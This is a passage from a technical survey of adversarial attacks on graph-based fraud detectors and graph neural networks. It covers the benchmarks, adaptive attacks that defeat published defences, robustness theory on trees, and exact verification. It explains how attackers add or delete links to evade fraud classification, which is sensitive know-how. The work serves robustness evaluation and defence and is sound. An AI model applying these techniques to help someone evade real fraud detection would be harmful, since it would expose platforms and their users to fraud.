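Each attack did best on the kind of model it was designed for. Wang and Gong's attack worked almost as well on the other methods that spread scores along links, and it raised the rate for DeepWalk from 4% to 71%. Nettack did ten points better on the GCN but much worse on everything else.

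Wang and Gong suspect that the GCN resists their attack because it uses more complex patterns in the graph. The way it weights neighbours may also help. The attack favours honest accounts with many honest friends, because these tend to have the most negative scores in LinLBP, but a GCN gives a neighbour less weight the more links that neighbour has.

The comparison covers only Facebook, because Nettack couldn't handle the three larger networks. Nettack took nine hours on Facebook, compared with ten seconds for Wang and Gong's attack. On Twitter, Wang and Gong's attack raised the false-negative rate of standard belief propagation from 0% to 81% and that of the random-walk classifier from 3% to 80%. The GCN and the embedding methods could not run on a network of that size.

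### When inference survives on a tree

These experiments show that particular attacks succeed, but not whether a better detector could have resisted them. *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation* (Hopkins and Li, 2024) answers a similar question for a simpler problem, in which the attacker falsifies labels but does not change the links.

The model starts with a root node whose sign is + or − with equal probability. The root has $d$ children, each of which has $d$ children, and so on for $t$ generations. Each child takes its parent's sign with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and the opposite sign otherwise. An observer sees only the signs of the last generation, the leaves, and has to work out the probability that the root is +.

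Belief propagation does this exactly by working up from the leaves. If $X_i$ is the belief about child $i$, from −1 for certainly − to 1 for certainly +, the belief about the parent is

$$\frac{\prod_i(1+\varepsilon X_i) - \prod_i(1-\varepsilon X_i)}{\prod_i(1+\varepsilon X_i) + \prod_i(1-\varepsilon X_i)}.$$

The account with one fraudulent and two honest friends is a tree of this kind with a single generation and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Putting in 1, −1 and −1 for the friends gives −0.1, which matches the 45% calculated earlier.

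Whether distant leaves carry information about the root depends on $d\varepsilon^2$. After $t$ generations, each leaf's sign has correlation $\varepsilon^t$ with the root's, so the sum of all $d^t$ leaves shifts towards the root's sign by $(d\varepsilon)^t$ on average. Random variation moves the sum by at least about $\sqrt{d^t}$. As $t$ grows, the shift outgrows this variation only if $d\varepsilon^2 > 1$, the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, every parent needs more than 25 children to exceed this threshold.

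The adversary sees all the leaves and flips some of their signs before the observer looks. The outcome depends heavily on which leaves the adversary may choose:

| Adversary | What it may flip | Can the observer still infer the root? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | no choice; each leaf flips with a fixed probability below 1/2 | yes, above the threshold |
| Semirandom | any leaves within a randomly drawn share $\rho$ | yes, if $d\varepsilon^2 > C\log\frac{d}{1-\varepsilon}$ and $\rho$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon$ |
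| Spread | any $c$ leaves in every subtree of height $k$ | yes, if $d\varepsilon^2 > C\log d$ and $k$ is large enough for $c$ |
| Fraction | any share $\rho$ of all leaves | no, in deep trees, however small $\rho$ is |

The last row follows from a count. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a + root has 60% + children on average and a − root has 40%, so the adversary can disguise one as the other by changing a fifth of the children. To disguise each of those children, it changes a fifth of that child's own children, and so on down the tree. After $t$ generations, it has to change $0.2^t$ of the leaves. In a tree with 50 children per node and four generations, that is about 10,000 of 6.25 million leaves, or 0.16%. The adversary doesn't see the generations between the root and the leaves, but it can sample plausible labels for them based on the leaves.

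A semirandom adversary can't concentrate its flips in this way, because the leaves it may flip are chosen at random. Hopkins and Li's proof allows $\rho = \varepsilon/4$, which is 5% of the leaves when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. That is about thirty times the share that was enough for a successful attack when the adversary could choose freely. They don't work out the constant $C$, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 50 children per node would be enough.

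The proof compares the beliefs computed from the true and the altered leaves. One generation above the leaves, the expected difference is already at most a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, and it at least halves with each further generation towards the root. An adversary who sees every leaf can coordinate flips in distant parts of the tree, so Hopkins and Li bound the damage using what separate adversaries could do, each confined to one subtree. This proof applies to ordinary belief propagation without modification. Against the spread adversary, however, the observer first flips each leaf at random with a small probability, so that no small group of leaves can be decisive.

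This result is close to the best possible, because a semirandom adversary can hide the root completely once $\rho$ is a large enough multiple of $\varepsilon$. The case between the Kesten–Stigum threshold and the theorem's higher threshold remains open. In the related problem of finding communities in random networks, an adversary can raise the threshold by a constant factor even by making only changes that seem helpful.

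On a social network, an attacker who buys a batch of leaked passwords gets accounts more or less at random, like the semirandom adversary, while one who can break into any account they choose is closer to the fraction adversary.

### What is missing for networks with loops

None of this protects LinLBP from Wang and Gong's attack, because that attack adds links to compromised accounts instead of changing their labels, and Hopkins and Li's adversary can't change links. Wang and Gong's attacker also started with randomly compromised accounts under the categorical scheme, and still got 68% to 92% of connected targets misclassified.

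The theorems also require a tree. On Wang and Gong's Facebook network, the average clustering coefficient of the connected targets was 0.54, so roughly half of a typical target's pairs of friends were friends with each other. Each such pair forms a loop with the target, and evidence can travel around it. The halving argument depends on separate subtrees that share no leaves, and such a network cannot be divided into them. Hopkins and Li point to recent robust methods for finding communities in random networks. Those networks do contain loops, but sparse ones look like trees around most nodes.

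For LinLBP, an operator can bound the effect of false labels even when there are loops. If the scores converge, they equal $(I - wA)^{-1}q$, so relabelling a known fraudster $v$ as honest lowers the score of node $u$ by exactly

$$2\theta\left[(I - wA)^{-1}\right]_{uv}.$$

The operator can add up the largest of these drops to check whether a given number of false labels would clear $u$. This check can show only that the prediction would stay the same, whereas Hopkins and Li prove that the inferred probability stays close to the correct one. It also doesn't cover added or deleted links, which change the matrix itself. The certificates for personalised PageRank cover such changes, but they assume that each node divides a fixed total weight among its links. In LinLBP, every new link adds its full weight.

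## How well do the attacks hold up under fair testing?

Most of the success rates quoted so far come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Each group of researchers chose its own targets, budgets and victim models, so a rate of 80% in one paper and 60% in another doesn't show which attack is stronger. Results for defences are also hard to interpret, because designers usually tested their defences against attacks that weren't designed to overcome them.

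### Seven attacks under the same rules

Ngo and colleagues compared attacks under a single protocol. They ran 453,461 experiments, counting each training of a model as one, and spent more than three quarters of them on tuning the models. They tested six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on four ordinary GNNs and nine models with defences. Besides Nettack, PR-BCD and the projected gradient descent (PGD) of Xu and colleagues, the published attacks were:

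- FGA, which flips the edges with the strongest gradients
- SGA, which searches only a small part of the graph around the target
- GOttack, which considers only nodes in certain structural positions

The attacker is grey-box and changes one to five edges to mislead one target. For each network except the largest, Ngo and colleagues split the nodes at random five times, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On each split they trained the victim under many settings (2,187 combinations for the GCN) and kept the version that did best on the validation nodes. They also tuned the attackers' surrogates.

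They then picked 50 targets that the victim classified correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten at random. Most earlier studies had copied Nettack's selection of ten nodes with large margins, ten with small margins and twenty at random, which can include almost no nodes with many links.

The table shows the share of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified when the attacker changed one edge in the graph after training. Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, and OGB-arXiv is a citation network of 169,343 papers. L¹D-RND is the baseline.

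| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 30% | 28% | 34% | 2% | 3% | – |
| FGA | 28% | 25% | 36% | 62% | 62% | – |
| PGD | 29% | 25% | 34% | 48% | 44% | – |
| PR-BCD | 32% | 35% | 30% | 70% | 58% | 23% |
| SGA | 26% | 23% | 34% | 52% | 45% | 37% |
| GOttack | 29% | 26% | 36% | 13% | 23% | – |
| L¹D-RND | 13% | 15% | 11% | 25% | 22% | 16% |

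On the first three networks, the published attacks performed similarly. PR-BCD did best on Cora and Citeseer, but it had an advantage there because its surrogate was a GCN, like the model under attack. Against the other three ordinary models, PR-BCD no longer beat FGA when the attacker changed the graph after training. With a budget of two to five edges, Nettack had the highest success rate in 36 of 48 comparisons.

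### The choice of targets

Attacks misled only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets in the three citation networks, even though the models had no defence and were trained on the altered graph. The next table shows how steeply success falls as the target's degree rises. It averages results for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four ordinary models, with the graph changed after training.

| Links of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
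|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The mix of targets can therefore determine the main success rate a paper reports. On Cora, if three quarters of the targets had one link and the rest had fifteen, the average success rate would be about 70%. With the same attacks and models, it would be about 35% if those proportions were reversed. In the benchmark itself, choosing targets partly by degree lowered success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. The largest effects were on Pubmed, where PR-BCD's success rate against the GCN fell by 26 points at a budget of three edges.

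These figures don't show that a well-connected node is robust in every sense, since five edges are only a tenth of the links of a node that has fifty. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used a budget for each single target that grew with the target's degree, and found that the number of changes needed to mislead the model about a node was usually proportional to the node's number of links. A popular account on a social network is therefore safer if every false friendship is equally hard for the attacker to add, but not if the attacker can add friendships in bulk.

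A high degree doesn't always protect a node. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node, compared with two in Cora, yet PR-BCD misled the GCN on 70% of Squirrel targets by changing one edge.

### Tuning, heterophily and size

Tuning the victim model raised or lowered attack success rates by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 19. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings, but on Pubmed a tuned GraphSAGE was harder to attack. Testing on an untuned model can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack would work against a model prepared for use.

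The ranking of the attacks also depended on the network. Ngo and colleagues ranked the seven attacks in every setting, with 1 as the best. Across the ordinary models, Nettack's average rank was 1.64 on homophilous networks but 5.48 on heterophilous ones, where only one attack did worse. On heterophilous networks, FGA improved from 3.10 to 1.92 and became the strongest attack, while the baseline improved from 6.27 to 2.33.

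Heterophily may not be the only cause, because the two Wikipedia networks are also much denser than the citation networks. Some of the results are also unstable. The baseline's 25% on Squirrel has a standard deviation of 33 points across runs, so the average is a poor guide to its result on another split.

On OGB-arXiv, only PR-BCD, SGA and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because their full table of node pairs takes more than 100 GB. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target, whereas SGA needed about half a second. SGA was the most effective of the three that finished. With five edges, it misled the GCN on 59% of targets and GraphSAGE on 71%.

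Ngo and colleagues note that a network of this size is still small by industry standards. The Twitter network that Wang and Gong attacked has over a hundred times as many nodes. Most of the attacks in the benchmark have therefore been demonstrated only on networks far smaller than those that would interest a real attacker.

### A baseline without a model

L¹D-RND uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change, it chooses at random between adding and deleting a link:

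1. To add a link, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet the target's neighbours and connects the target to the one with the most links.
2. To delete a link, it draws a sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, it adds up the absolute values of the features of that neighbour and the nodes linked to it, then removes the neighbour with the largest total.

It took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 Cora targets with one edge each, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

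On undefended models in homophilous networks, L¹D-RND came last of the seven. This is consistent with the low weight that a GCN gives to neighbours with many links. But when Ngo and colleagues added defences on the same networks, L¹D-RND had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 comparisons when the attack came after training, and in 18 of 45 when it came before. Against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered data, it was best in 26 of 30 comparisons.

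Ngo and colleagues suggest that L¹D-RND succeeds because hubs disturb the flow of data through the network and the defences are designed for more sophisticated changes. Another probable reason is that the other attacks choose their edges on an undefended surrogate, and those edges can become less effective when the victim filters or reweights the graph. L¹D-RND does not choose edges this way, so it avoids the problem. Its success is therefore weak evidence that choosing hubs is a good attack, but stronger evidence that transferred attacks are a poor test of a defence.

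### Attacks designed around the defence

Suppose the operator in the averaging example adds a filter that deletes every link between accounts whose values differ by more than 0.7. The fraudster again has the value 0.9 and friends at 0.6 and 0.3. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter befriends the user at 0.1, as before. The filter removes that link, the average stays at 0.60, and the defence appears to work perfectly.

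An attacker who knows the rule looks for friends the filter will accept. One friend at 0.25 lowers the average only to 0.51, but two lower it to 0.46, and the account is classified as ordinary. With the defence in place, the attacker needs two friendships instead of one. A test that used only the first attacker would not have shown that the defence can still be beaten.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* applied this reasoning to published defences. Before running any experiments, the researchers sorted 49 defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category.

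| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes links between nodes with too few features in common, then trains a GCN |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only its main patterns |
| ProGNN | learns new edge weights along with the model, favouring sparse graphs whose linked nodes are similar |
| GRAND | trains on many randomly altered copies of the data and rewards consistent predictions |
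| GNNGuard | compares neighbours' representations in each layer and filters out links between dissimilar nodes |
| RGCN | represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median, which extreme values affect less |

The adaptive attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence. An existing gradient attack isn't always enough against the defended model, because the defence may block the gradients. For example, a filter that deletes a link outright gives the attacker no information about how that link would have affected the prediction. The researchers switched off or smoothed such steps while searching for changes, then tested the changes on the complete defence. They also adjusted the attacker's loss, tuned the attacks' settings, and tried attacks that don't use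 gradients.

SVD-GCN's approximation removes many of the edges that Nettack adds, and its gradients are unstable. To get usable gradients, the researchers estimated how well each possible edge fitted the main patterns of the original matrix, so that the attack could favour edges that would survive the approximation. Getting a first working version took three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. Attacking ProGNN required several tricks at once, including training a set of stand-in models from different random starting points, because changes found on one model often failed on another.

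### How much of the robustness disappeared

The comparison used the Cora-ML and Citeseer datasets. It covered attacks on single nodes and on the whole test set, both before and after training. The researchers generated the non-adaptive attacks against an ordinary GCN. For each budget, they kept the most damaging attack they found, which gives a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget.

To summarise the curve for attacks on the whole test set, they compared it with the accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ of an MLP, which ignores links:

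$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right)\,db.$$

The integral stops at the budget $b_0$ where the attacked model becomes no better than the MLP, since beyond that point an operator would do better without the graph. The researchers rescaled the result so that 0% matches the MLP and 100% means perfect accuracy throughout. For single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the curve.

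Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by an average of 40% in relative terms, so a score of 50% would fall to 30%. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Nearly half of the defences did worse than a tuned GCN with no defence, and most of the others did about as well. With 2% of edges changed on Cora-ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy was already below 24%. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, though less than originally reported.

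Several defences did poorly with their published settings, so the researchers retuned all of them to resist attacks better without losing accuracy on the clean graph. This favoured the defences, but their scores are still only upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. The evidence comes from two small citation networks, and the results differed between them. GRAND, for example, did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

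### Why GNNGuard's 5% is not a guarantee

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, defences look much more useful. GNNGuard did best on the homophilous networks. The seven attacks misled it on an average of 5.01% of targets when they changed one edge after training, and 5.92% when they changed one edge before training.

The two sets of results concern different questions. Ngo and colleagues studied the case where neither side knows the other's model or strategy, so they left out attacks designed to get around each defence. They ran one adaptive version of PR-BCD, though, and report that it differed only marginally from the version with a fixed surrogate. But using the defended model's gradients doesn't necessarily make an attack strong, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* describes how much adjustment a strong attack can need.

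An outsider who doesn't know that the operator uses GNNGuard may do no better than the benchmark suggests, but one who does know can look for changes that GNNGuard handles badly. Deleting edges was unusually effective against it in the adaptive tests, which makes sense because a filter that rejects false links can't restore genuine ones. The 5.01% is also an average over attacks, and a determined attacker would use the best one. It applies to only one edge; with five edges, the average over both settings rose to 17.61%.

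On Chameleon, no attack made GNNGuard misclassify any target at any budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge. Linked pages in a heterophilous network tend to differ, so a filter that keeps only edges between similar nodes can remove them all. The model then makes no use of links, as with an MLP, so changing them has no effect. The benchmark selects only targets that the model already classifies correctly, so the attack success rate doesn't measure any accuracy the model lost by discarding the graph.

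The timing of an attack can also make a defence look more robust than it is. RUNG, a defence that gives less weight to links between very different nodes, performed best on the heterophilous networks. When attacks came after training, none misled it on more than 3% of Squirrel targets by changing one edge, but when RUNG trained on the altered graph, FGA misled it on 21%.

### Proving that no attack exists

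Exact verification can prove a prediction safe within stated limits, whereas failed attacks cannot, however many are tried. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a verifier called GNNev, which either proves that no permitted change alters a prediction or finds a change that does.

The tester first lists the links an attacker could add or delete and limits how many can change across the whole graph and at each node. GNNev represents each possible addition or deletion as a yes-or-no variable and writes the model's calculations as equations and inequalities. It adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one, then uses a standard optimisation program to check whether all these constraints can hold at once. If they can't, the prediction is safe from any attack within those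 limits.

GNNev starts at the model's last layer. It computes the ranges of values that the earlier layers could produce and checks whether any values within those ranges would change the prediction. If none would, it can stop. Otherwise it adds the previous layer's equations and checks again. Stopping early saves work because the number of nodes involved usually grows quickly with each layer.

In the averaging example, whether the prediction is safe depends on which changes the attacker may make. Suppose the fraudster with friends at 0.6 and 0.3 can only delete friendships. Dropping the first friend leaves the average at 0.60, dropping the second raises it to 0.75, and dropping both raises it to 0.90. No deletion clears the account, so the prediction is provably safe against deletions, but adding one friend at 0.1 would clear the account.

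Liu and colleagues tested three-layer GraphSAGE models, with a limit of five minutes per prediction on one processor core. The table shows results for models that sum the data from each node's neighbours, when the attacker may delete any edges up to the budget. ENZYMES has 600 biochemical graphs averaging 33 nodes, and the model classifies each graph as a whole.

| Deletions allowed | Cora: decided, of 2,708 | Cora: proven safe | ENZYMES: decided, of 600 | ENZYMES: proven safe |
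|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 2,544 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 2,404 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 2,259 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 2,708 | 2,251 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 2,708 | 2,251 | 544 | 2 |

In this table, "safe" covers only one rival class for each prediction. GNNev can check them all, but Liu and colleagues checked one to match an older verifier. Cora was easier than ENZYMES despite being a much larger graph, because a prediction for one paper depends only on the papers within three links of it. On ENZYMES, GNNev decided more cases with 50 deletions than with five, but in nearly all the additional cases it found that the attack succeeded.

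The largest networks in the study were Amazon, with 11,944 nodes, and Yelp, with 45,954. In each, Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 nodes that had between 2 and 200 other nodes within three links, so the results don't cover the best-connected nodes.

Link additions are the main obstacle to verification. In the node classification tests, the attacker could add only one randomly chosen link to each node, because verification slows down considerably as the list of possible links grows. Even with this restriction, 152 predictions on Citeseer remained undecided for a model that takes the maximum over neighbours, when the attacker had a budget of ten. On Cora, an attacker could link a target to any of about 2,700 other nodes, and no result in the study proves a prediction safe against all of these additions.

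GNNev can also check changes to features. One feature in the Amazon dataset is the length of the username, which users can choose. In a model that averages over neighbours, varying that length between 1 and 10 was enough to change the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested. This kind of change is easier to relate to what a real attacker could do than most edge budgets are.

Like the certificates for personalised PageRank, these proofs don't cover poisoning. Liu and colleagues report that another verifier, RobLight, is faster, but it handles only changes to links and doesn't produce certificates that others can check.

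### What a success rate needs beside it

Suppose a paper reports that its attack misled 60% of targets. To interpret that number, a reader needs at least the following:

- how the researchers chose the targets, whether the model classified them correctly beforehand, and the success rate for nodes with few, several and many links
- the budget both as a number of changes and as a share of each target's links, with some check on whether the original label is still correct
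- what the attacker knew, which links or features they could change, and whether the model trained before or after the changes
- how the researchers tuned the victim and the surrogate, and how much the results varied over several random splits
- the model's accuracy on the clean graph, next to that of a model that ignores links
- the result of random changes and of a cheap rule such as L¹D-RND under the same budget
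- the size of the graph, the computing time, and any runs that failed to finish

A paper that proposes a defence also has to report the strongest adaptive attack its designers could find at each budget. As a quick first check, they can run the defence on the altered graphs released with *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. If any of those graphs removes the defence's advantage over an ordinary GCN, the defence isn't robust in the worst case. Passing this check is much weaker evidence, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the set had not included graphs designed specifically to break it.
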